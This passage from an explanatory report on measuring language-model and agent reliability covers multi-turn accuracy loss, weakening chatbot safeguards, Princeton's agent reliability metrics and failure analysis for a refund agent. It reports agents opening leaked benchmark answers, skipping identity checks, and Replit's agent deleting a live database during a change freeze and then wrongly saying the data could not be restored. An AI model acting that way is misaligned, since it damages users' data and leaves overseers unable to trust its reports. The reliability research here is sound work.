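A real user would rarely reveal facts as slowly as the simulated one. However, in a smaller test of 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had the same trouble when the information was split across just two messages. The simulation also made success easier by letting a model make several attempts and ending as soon as one was correct. A real user often can't tell which attempt is correct.

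### Aptitude and unreliability

A model's average score can fall because its best work gets worse or because its results vary more. Laban and colleagues separated these causes using the ten scores for each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly how well the model does in a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between good and bad runs. The scores below are invented.

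| Condition | Scores in ten runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 70, 70, 80, 85, 90, 90, 95, 95, 95, 95 | 86.5 | 95 | 95 − 70 = 25 |
| Several messages | 30, 30, 40, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 80, 80 | 56 | 80 | 80 − 30 = 50 |

In this example, aptitude falls by 16% and unreliability doubles. In the real results, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because unreliability starts from a lower number. But bad runs still decline more than good ones in the invented scores, losing 40 points compared with 15.

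Aptitude is a generous measure for tasks with only right and wrong answers. If a model scores 100 in two runs out of ten and fails the rest, its aptitude, which is its 90th percentile score, is 100, but a user who asks once has a 20% chance of a correct answer. The average is more informative for that user. The same problem comes up with agents, where developers need to know whether repeated runs all succeed.

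Developers can reduce variation by lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. When the whole instruction came in one message, setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. When the instruction was spread over several messages, unreliability stayed near 30 even with both the model and the simulated user at zero. Replies still vary slightly at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

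### Results with later models

Laban's team later retested models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the two figures appear to use different baselines. The 39% was relative to accuracy with the original instruction, whereas The Decoder describes the new baseline as accuracy with all the pieces in a single message. On the newer baseline, the 2025 loss would have been about 36% (1 − 0.61/0.951).

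Letting a chatbot look up documents doesn't remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that search tools improved models' answers to factual questions, but every search method it tested still did worse on average when the question came in pieces.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's own earlier replies mislead it, using five models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". This raised the final score by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100. In a smaller set of conversations, the gain was 6.9 points, and 6.8 when the replacement text was as long as the original replies, so the gain did not come from shortening the conversation.

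The researchers then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure may overstate the benefit of replacing a reply, because they made about six attempts per conversation and some failed conversations might have gone better on a second run anyway. The harmful reply is also much easier to find afterwards, when the correct answer is known, than during the conversation. The small average gain suggests that deleting all of a model's earlier replies would not solve the problem.

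### Safeguards over a long conversation

A chatbot's safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training "may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. People in distress may well talk to it for hours, so this failure could affect the users who most need protection.

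OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happens or how many messages it takes. Longer conversations offer more chances to fail, so they could have a higher failure rate even if safeguards don't weaken. To detect weakening, a tester has to compare the failure rate of, say, the fifth reply with that of the fiftieth, using similar messages at both points.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's later claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. This is encouraging, but the figure is OpenAI's own, and its meaning depends on whether it is a percentage of replies or of whole conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further updates for cases where signs of risk emerge gradually, so the company evidently still saw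 room for improvement.

Other users hide a harmful purpose by spreading it over several messages. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) sets out how developers should test for this. Anthropic warns that a model "that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). In one of its examples, a user presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner (described in Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Each question may seem harmless on its own, but together they suggest that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target.

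In Anthropic's method, one AI model plays the user and responds to the model being tested. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives a single inappropriate reply. This rule is sensible because good replies don't undo the harm of one set of dangerous instructions. However, testers should compare models over conversations of equal length, or the model with longer conversations will look worse just because it had more chances to fail.

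Anthropic also warns against counting refusals as a measure of safety. A model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly but leave people without help. As with the photographs the eye-screening system rejected, whether a refusal is useful depends on what happens to the person next. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

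Developers have to test chatbots both with scammers who escalate their requests and with distressed people in long conversations, because a model could resist the scammer and still fail the person in distress. Unlike the scammer, the distressed person usually isn't trying to defeat the safeguards.

### Remedies and how well they work

A chatbot can ask clarifying questions when facts are missing, but CARE-Bench suggests that a short instruction to the model isn't enough to solve the problem. Training may help more. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for correct answers and for holding back when it lacks information. Performance on the split-instruction tests improved from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate of appropriate abstention rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. In these tests, the missing facts always arrive eventually. A real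 patient may not know the answer to a question, or may give up after six questions, so a developer should also measure how many people finish the conversation.

Restating the facts helps with information the user has already given. Laban and colleagues tried this on four of their tasks in two ways, by repeating all the earlier facts with every new message and by repeating them once at the end.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
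|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one new message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The same, with earlier facts repeated every time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| The same, with all facts repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

For GPT-4o, repeating the facts every time recovered 6.2 of the 33.9 points lost, or 18%. Repeating them at the end recovered 52%, but software can't know in advance which message will be a user's last. Neither worked nearly as well as giving a model all the facts in a new conversation, probably because the old conversation still contains the early wrong answers.

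Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the chatbot to consolidate everything they have told it, and to take the result to a new conversation. This is easy to do, and good evidence supports starting afresh, at least for tasks like these. The user should read the summary first, since the model may have dropped a fact or included one of its own assumptions. The summary will also lack any symptom the user never mentioned.

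Starting a new conversation could be dangerous for someone in crisis, because it may lack the earlier mention of suicidal intent that the safeguards depend on. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was researching ways to respond appropriately when a person expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. A chatbot may need to discard its earlier guesses about a maths problem but keep a warning sign about its user, and a rule based only on conversation length can't do both.

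The case for testing with real people is the strongest, because simulated users can leave out the behaviour that causes failures. The simulated user in Laban and colleagues' study knew every fact and had revealed them all by the end of the conversation, unless the model succeeded sooner. It never misunderstood a reply or had to decide whether to believe one. Researchers can't learn from such a test that people omit symptoms or ignore correct advice. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations are not representative of real ones, and think their results probably underestimate the problem.

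Simulations are still useful because they are cheap. Laban and colleagues spent about $5,000 on more than 200,000 simulated conversations, or roughly 2.5 cents each. A developer could use simulations to find weaknesses in every new version, and then run a trial with people before a major release. The trial would need about 370 people in each group, each judging one case, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 35% to 45% correct. A large company could afford that, but the trial would have to finish before the next model replaced the one being tested.

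Even trials with real people have limits, because someone judging a medical scenario isn't in pain or frightened and may describe symptoms more calmly than a patient would. For conversations about suicide, researchers can't ethically test a model on people in crisis to see whether it fails. Developers will have to rely on simulations, with clinicians checking both the simulated users and the model's replies, and on careful review of failures in actual use.

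## Measuring whether an AI agent does the same job twice

A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an AI agent acts on its own decisions, for example by cancelling a booking or paying a refund. A company that wants an agent to handle thousands of refunds needs to know whether it will get the same request right every time or only most of the time. Agent benchmarks usually run each task once and report the success rate, which doesn't measure how consistently the agent handles the same task.

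Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure whether AI agents perform consistently when they repeat a task. They ran the same tasks repeatedly on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and scored each model on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They define predictability as how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety as only how often and how badly an agent breaks rules during legitimate work.

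### The tasks

The team used two existing benchmarks. It took 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. An answer is correct only if it matches the reference answer. People typically get over 90% of GAIA's questions right. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline by talking to a simulated customer. It succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the correct state. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

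The team ran each task five times with identical instructions, then again with five rewordings, with simulated tool faults, and with altered data formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They set the temperature to zero for every model that supported this setting, but results still varied, probably because of tiny differences in how servers carry out the calculations. Developers who use a higher temperature to get better results may see even less consistency.

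### Two agents that both score 90%

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of succeeding each time it attempts any task, while agent B always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Both have an average success rate of 90%. The table also gives pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks.

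| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Outcome consistency | (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 | 1 |
| At least one success in eight runs (pass@8) | 1 − 0.1^8, almost 1 | 0.9 |
| Eight successes in eight runs (pass^8) | 0.9^8 = 0.43 | 0.9 |

B is usually easier to deploy, because once the company has found the tenth task, it can send those requests to a person. It can't do this with A, whose failures can fall on any task. But A is better if something can check each result and a failed attempt does no damage, as when a programmer's automatic tests catch an error. A second attempt by A then works nine times in ten, while B fails the tenth task however often it tries.

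An agent that fails a task on every run also gets a perfect outcome consistency score for that task. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, succeeded in only 20.5% of its runs on the airline tasks, but Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists its outcome consistency as 0.761. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, succeeded in 60.3% of its runs and had an outcome consistency of 0.795, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

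These figures fit three runs per airline task better than the five in the published protocol. A success rate of 60.3% matches 47 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks run three times), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs. If there were three runs, GPT-5.2 had the same outcome every time on 20 of the 26 tasks and Claude 3 Haiku on 19, so their consistency differs by only one task. In that case, Claude 3 Haiku failed at least 16 tasks in all three runs, while GPT-5.2 solved 18 or 19 tasks (roughly 70%) at least once but only 12 or 13 (50% or less) in all three.

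Using few runs makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. With K runs, the measured score for a task averages (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K, so agent A would average 0.71 after five runs and 0.76 after three, although its true consistency is 0.64. The score also depends only on whether each run succeeds or fails, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers counts as perfectly consistent.

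The team has corrected the formula once. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, the draft version overestimated the variation between runs and gave a task zero unless every run agreed. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored 0 on that task instead of 0.36. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the team says its general finding held after the correction. The old score was, in effect, the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. It didn't distinguish four successes in five from three, but a buyer might find it easier to understand.

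### Different routes and different costs

Two runs can reach the same result in different ways, so the team compared both the mix of actions in each pair of runs and their order. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, searches for flights and changes the ticket. On the next run, it searches for flights, looks up the booking and changes the ticket. The mix is identical, so it scores 1. To score the order, the team divided the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of the longer one, then subtracted the result from 1. Here, two edits and a length of three actions give 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

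Agents in the study tended to choose similar actions but vary their order. The dashboard's GAIA page (Princeton University, *Benchmark*) lists consistency scores of 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and 0.53 to 0.79 for their order. Order is often unimportant, but an agent that pays a refund before checking the customer's identity has made a mistake even if the customer turns out to be genuine. A company may want variety in brainstorming, and the team suggests leaving this measure out where it doesn't suit the job.

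Resource consistency covers costs, time and calls to other software. For each, the team divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. The score is e^(−a), where a is the average of these ratios. Scores on GAIA ranged from 0.54 to 0.77, which means the standard deviation averaged about 62% of the mean at the lowest score and 26% at the highest. A company with a fixed budget would have to allow for this variation even if every answer were right.

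The overall consistency score weights outcomes, routes and resources equally. An agent can therefore raise its score by making its spending more consistent from run to run, even if its outcomes are no more consistent.

### Rewording and broken tools

The robustness score is accuracy under a disturbance divided by baseline accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when customers reword their requests scores 0.75.

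The ratio compares an agent only with itself, so a weak agent can score very well. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku scored 1.00 for robustness to rewording and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87. But customers who type carelessly would be much better off with GPT-5.2, because 0.87 of its baseline is about 53% of tasks, more than twice Claude 3 Haiku's success rate with the original wording.

Models differed more in how well they handled reworded tasks than in how well they handled tool faults or format changes. On GAIA, scores for rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded the tasks in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. Rabanser and colleagues think rewording hurts performance more on GAIA than on the airline tasks because an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start an entirely different web search. The airline system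 allows only a limited set of actions, so a misreading changes less of what the agent does.

Some rewordings also changed how hard the task was. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out. Other rewordings could have lost a detail, and the paper describes only automatic clean-up and the removal of very short texts. A person should check such rewordings before anyone blames a model for failing on them.

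The agents appeared to cope very well with broken tools. All but one scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on GAIA when the researchers injected faults such as timeouts, server errors and incomplete data. Each call had a 0.2 probability of a fault, but the published pseudocode retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent therefore receives a fault on only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and on a task with ten calls it has an 81% chance of receiving none.

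The mix of faults was also fairly easy to handle. Nine in ten were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures, all of which produce an explicit error. Only one in twenty was a partial response, such as a list of flights with some missing, which an agent might mistake for the whole list. The high scores are good evidence that these agents can handle occasional, obvious faults when the surrounding software retries for them, but weak evidence of how they would handle an hour-long outage.

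The format changes were similarly mild, such as changing "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" and renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber". GAIA scores were between 0.91 and 1.00. The team acknowledges that its tests cover only some of the changes agents meet in use, leaving out new versions of a tool and reorganised databases.

### Whether an agent knows when it will fail

To measure calibration, the team sorts tasks into groups by the agent's stated confidence. If group b has n_b of the N tasks, the calibration error is the sum over groups of (n_b/N) × |success rate − average confidence|, and the score is one minus this error. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on 60 of 100 tasks and gets 60% of them right, and is 50% confident on the other 40 and gets half of them right. The error is 0.6 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.18, so the score is 0.82.

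Discrimination is the AUC described earlier for the sepsis model, here the chance that a successful task had higher stated confidence than a failed one. The overall predictability score is one minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Better calibration and better discrimination both raise this score, although it isn't calculated directly from either measure.

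The improvement in calibration was clearest in Anthropic's models. But an agent can become better calibrated just by succeeding more often. An agent that always states 90% confidence gets a predictability score of 0.35 if it succeeds on 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeds on 80%, even though its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures in either case.

Something like this seems to have happened on the airline tasks. Claude 3 Haiku's calibration score was 0.329 and GPT-5.2's was 0.728, but the paper describes severe overconfidence in all the models on these tasks. If both models were overconfident at every level, their average stated confidence was almost the same, at about 88%, and GPT-5.2's better score came entirely from its higher success rate. This can't explain every improvement, because some newer models rate themselves differently. Claude Opus 4.7, for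 example, was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models got worse. It started from a poor level on the airline tasks, though, and GPT-5.2 scored only 0.567 there, barely above chance. For most models, setting aside the airline cases they were least confident about raised accuracy no more than setting aside cases at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An airline that sent low-confidence cases to its staff would therefore gain little from most of these agents' own confidence ratings.

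The team relied on those ratings because customers of commercial models usually can't see the internal signals that might give better estimates. A company with records of past successes and failures could train its own predictor, but would have to retrain it for each new model.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation).

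GPT-4o checks the record of each run for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount, changing a booking without the customer's consent or skipping an identity check. The most serious violation in a run gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of runs, with an average severity of 0.70, so its safety score was 1 − 0.64 × 0.70 = 0.55. GPT-5.2 broke a rule in 5% of runs, with an average severity of 0.625, and scored 0.97. GPT-5.2 scored higher almost entirely because it broke rules less often, since its violations were nearly as serious. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

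The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because severe failures are rare, and an average would hide them. Suppose an agent scores 0.90 on each of the other dimensions and causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of runs. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score from 0.90 to 0.92. Yet at 10,000 requests a week, it would cause about 100 severe incidents a week. They therefore want companies to treat safety as a limit that an agent must meet whatever its other scores.

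This is the right decision, but the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs also gets 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, so a buyer would have to ask separately for the number of severe violations.

Using a model as judge is another weakness, which the team acknowledges. When violations are rarer, a larger share of the judge's flags will be false, as with the spam filter and the sepsis alerts. People could check the flagged runs, but they would also need to read a sample of the unflagged ones to find violations the judge missed.

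Some of the severity weights also look too lenient. The judge's instructions classify exposing personal data as high severity, with a score of 6 to 8 out of 10, but the final calculation puts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 in the medium group, with a weight of 0.5.

### How much reliability has improved

The team's main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 scored 0.79 for reliability on GAIA and 0.89 on the airline tasks, according to its dashboard page, Princeton University's *Agent*. A company that read only the airline result would overestimate the model's reliability on open-ended research.

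As of late November 2026, Princeton University's dashboard still had the same 15 agents, with none newer than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It had no results for Claude Opus 4.8, which was already out when the team wrote its update. It is unknown whether later models follow the same pattern.

Across both benchmarks, accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrower partly because an agent can score high on consistency and robustness while failing most tasks. The lowest-ranked agent fails five tasks in six but scores 0.72 for consistency and 0.92 for robustness, which leaves little room for either score to rise. Predictability accounts for more than three-quarters of the difference in reliability between the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked agents.

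Accuracy still improves more than reliability when both are measured by how far each agent falls short of a perfect score, but the gap is much smaller than on the original scales. Between the lowest-ranked agent and the highest, the shortfall in reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.13, or by 58%, while the failure rate drops from 83.3% to 25.4%, or by 70%.

Agents with the same overall reliability score can also differ in usefulness. On GAIA, an agent that answered 25.7% of questions correctly and one that answered 76.2% correctly both scored 0.82 for reliability. The separate measures are more informative to a buyer, particularly alongside the success rate.

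Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team attributes this to larger models having more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs vary more. Repeated failure probably contributes too, because an agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent. On GAIA, the least accurate agent got 12.9% of answers correct and the most accurate got 79.2%, yet both had an outcome consistency of 0.84. Comparing models only on tasks that each can solve at least once would help separate these explanations, as would publishing pass^k for every model.

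### Faulty tasks, leaked answers and scaffolds

A faulty benchmark can make a good agent look unreliable. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the dashboard's page on the verified airline tasks, describes the faults in the 24 tasks the team dropped. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. Some tasks involved dates in the past, so no agent could have done what the customer asked.

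GPT-5.2, in its most intensive reasoning setting, succeeded in 51.6% of runs on all 50 tasks (Princeton University, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*) and 67.7% of runs on the 26 verified tasks (Princeton University, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). Its calibration score rose from 0.676 on all tasks to 0.810 on the verified ones, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

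Removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve consistency across models. This makes sense because a correct agent can fail every time if the answer key is wrong, and the formula counts that as perfect consistency.

On GAIA, agents could sometimes look up the answers. The team discovered that its own software left them in a folder the agent could open, and that file paths revealed the name of the benchmark. Some agents also went straight to websites that host copies of GAIA. The team closed these routes before publishing its final results. An agent that looks up the answer will tend to be both accurate and consistent, so repeating the task five times would not expose the problem.

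Both cases concern the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and returns their results. The GAIA scaffold also lacked a component for opening spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that included one until the team fixed it. In December 2025, the group withdrew results for a different τ-bench scaffold because its worked examples included test tasks, according to Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline*.

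The reliability study used one scaffold for each benchmark, so its scores describe a model in that scaffold and could differ in another. *HAL*, the same Princeton University group's general leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on a third benchmark, CORE-Bench, when the group replaced its own scaffold with one built on Anthropic's Claude Code. Correcting some grading errors also raised the score. The group plans to repeat the reliability tests with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

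The results are also imprecise because there are only 26 airline tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of the airline's work, the 95% margin of error on GPT-5.2's outcome consistency is roughly ±0.14. That is precise enough to distinguish a very erratic agent from a steady one, but not to rank most of the models in the middle of the table. Running each task more often would not fix this, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks.

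### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

One objection to measuring reliability is that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that never fails is consistent, and it can accurately state 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep introducing harder ones.

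The more often an agent will do a job, the closer to perfect it has to be. The table compares agents like A, which have the same chance of success on every task, with agents like B, which always succeed on some tasks and always fail on the rest.

| Average success rate | Eight successes in a row, like A | Eight in a row, like B | 1,000 in a row, like A | 1,000 in a row, like B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
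| 90% | 0.43 | 0.90 | about 0 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.999 |

Once average success reaches 99.9%, the two kinds of agent are nearly the same over eight repetitions, so the objection is largely right there, but they still differ greatly over 1,000. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that an agent follows the rules. In one of the paper's examples, an agent successfully changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. Someone who guessed the reference could have made the same change.

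Near-perfect success is harder to reach on long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon, defined in the same way. The 80% horizon has typically been several times shorter.

The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. The odds are 1 to 1 at four hours, so they are 4 to 1, or 80%, at one hour. If the odds instead fall by only a third with each doubling, the 80% horizon is about 22 minutes. In the first case, a 99% success rate would require tasks of under two and a half minutes, though the curve shouldn't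 be trusted that far from the data. A company would be making a serious mistake if it treated four hours as the length of job it could safely delegate to the model.

Even the 80% horizon doesn't show whether a model does the same job twice. A model that succeeds on 80% of hour-long tasks might complete the same 80% every time and always fail the rest, or it might complete each task on 80% of attempts. To find out which, the company has to run each task several times and calculate a separate success rate for each.

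## Building an agent to a stated level of reliability

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle 2,000 refund requests a week, and wants to state how often the agent will fail. The shop and its figures are invented, but the steps address failures in real products and experiments.

The steps mostly follow Pan and colleagues, who adapt methods from older branches of reliability engineering. They also fit NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which has four functions: govern (accountability and control of changes), map (understanding the context), measure (testing and monitoring) and manage (reducing risks and improving the system). In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for designing assessments of AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation first decides what it wants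 to learn, then designs the measurements, carries them out, and questions the results. The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass, as Marks (2026) points out in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. Marks, a risk consultant, likes this flexibility, but it also means that a company could follow all four stages and still test very little.

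### What counts as a failed refund

The shop's target is that fewer than 1% of requests end in failure. It should count both wrong payments and false statements about its rules as failures.

In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked about the reduced fares, and the chatbot replied that customers could apply up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. A page linked from that reply said that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that the airline "did not take reasonable care" to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. It also rejected the idea that customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A chatbot can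 give many customers the same wrong answer. If 500 had relied on this one and received the same damages, Air Canada would have owed about C$325,000.

The shop therefore needs to record the severity of failures as well as their frequency. Pan and colleagues warn that agents' failures tend to be harmless but are occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the shop's failures divide as follows:

| Failure | Share of failures | Cost of each | Contribution to average cost |
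|---|---|---|---|
| Delay or confusing reply | 90% | $5 | $4.50 |
| Wrong refund or false promise | 9.9% | $100 | $9.90 |
| Runaway payments to many customers | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50.00 |

The average failure costs $64.40, and 78% of that comes from runaway payments, which make up one in a thousand failures. At a 1% failure rate, the shop would have 20 failures a week but only about one runaway payment a year. A three-month pilot would have a 77% chance of finishing without one, so a pilot with no runaway payments is weak evidence about the most expensive kind of failure.

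The operating envelope covers orders under $200 from the last 90 days, requests in English, and refunds to the original card. It also specifies the version of the refund policy and the tools the agent can use. Staff handle anything else, and the shop reports how often that happens.

### Two rows of a failure-mode table

Failure mode and effects analysis is an established engineering method in which a team lists the ways a system could fail before any failure occurs. For each possible failure, the team records the cause, the effect, a signal that would reveal it, and a control that would prevent or limit it. These two rows adapt entries from a longer table by Pan and colleagues.

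| Failure | Cause | Effect | Signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent promises a refund the policy doesn't allow | Outdated policy page, or an invented rule | Customer relies on the promise and the shop has to pay | Reply does not match the current policy | Agent quotes the dated policy text; unmatched replies go to staff |
| Agent deletes or changes other customers' orders | Its account has access to the whole database | Lost orders and missing records | An attempt to delete records or change more than one order | Account can change only the refund status of the current order; tested backups |

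The second row comes from an incident in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing an AI coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes to the project. Much of this account relies on Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it unacceptable.

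The agent must still have had permission to delete data during the freeze, because the deletion succeeded. This is why Pan and colleagues want separate software to enforce the limits on an agent, with no way for the agent to disable it. They recommend describing the agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access like an untrusted account's.

Nobody seems to have measured whether teams that fill in these tables build agents that fail less often. The case for using the tables rests on analogy with older engineering, and a table can include only the failures that somebody thought of. Still, filling one in takes little effort, and the second row would have led someone to ask the right question about Replit's permissions.

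### How ten steps compound

The shop's agent takes ten steps, from reading the message and finding the order to paying the refund and writing to the customer. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any error spoils the result, 0.99^10 = 90.4% of requests succeed. That leaves 191 failures a week. For 99% of requests to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

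The shop can instead check each step and repeat it if the check finds an error. If the check catches a share d of errors and the second attempt also succeeds 99% of the time, each step succeeds with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × d × 0.99.

| Share of errors the checks catch | Requests that succeed | Failures per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 191 |
| 50% | 95.1% | 99 |
| 80% | 97.9% | 41 |
| 95% | 99.4% | 12 |

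The checks have to catch about 91% of errors to reach the 1% target. This assumes that a second attempt fails no more often than the first, which is optimistic if the cause of the error remains. For example, an agent that misreads an ambiguous policy may misread it again. If only half of second attempts succeed, checks that catch 80% of errors raise the success rate to 94.2% instead of 97.9%.

Retrying a payment can also make an agent pay twice, if the payment system sent the money but its confirmation got lost. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number, so that the payment system rejects a second request with the same number.

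A deletion has to be reversed, because retrying the step won't bring the data back. After the Replit deletion, the agent wrote that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin recovered it. The shop should therefore rehearse restoring its database, and staff should check the backups themselves before accepting an agent's statement that data is gone.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

Before any money leaves, the shop could have two separate checkers review the refund. Suppose each misses 5% of errors. If p is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss an error is

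p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Errors both checkers miss | Missed per 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 26 |
| 1 | 5% | 50 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 almost triples the number of errors that get through.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a design in which several runs of a model vote on each step. Its basic calculation treats the runs' errors as independent because each run has a different random seed. If three runs are each wrong 5% of the time, a majority would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. But a new seed changes only the random choice of words. Every run still has the same training and reads the same policy page, so the runs can make the same mistake. The paper also analyses cases where errors are not independent.

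Copies of one model tend to fail together, according to experiments that Pan and colleagues cite, including those in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026). *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design that uses several AI checkers, treats the failures of checkers from the same model family as highly correlated, up to a correlation of 1, unless test data gives a better estimate.

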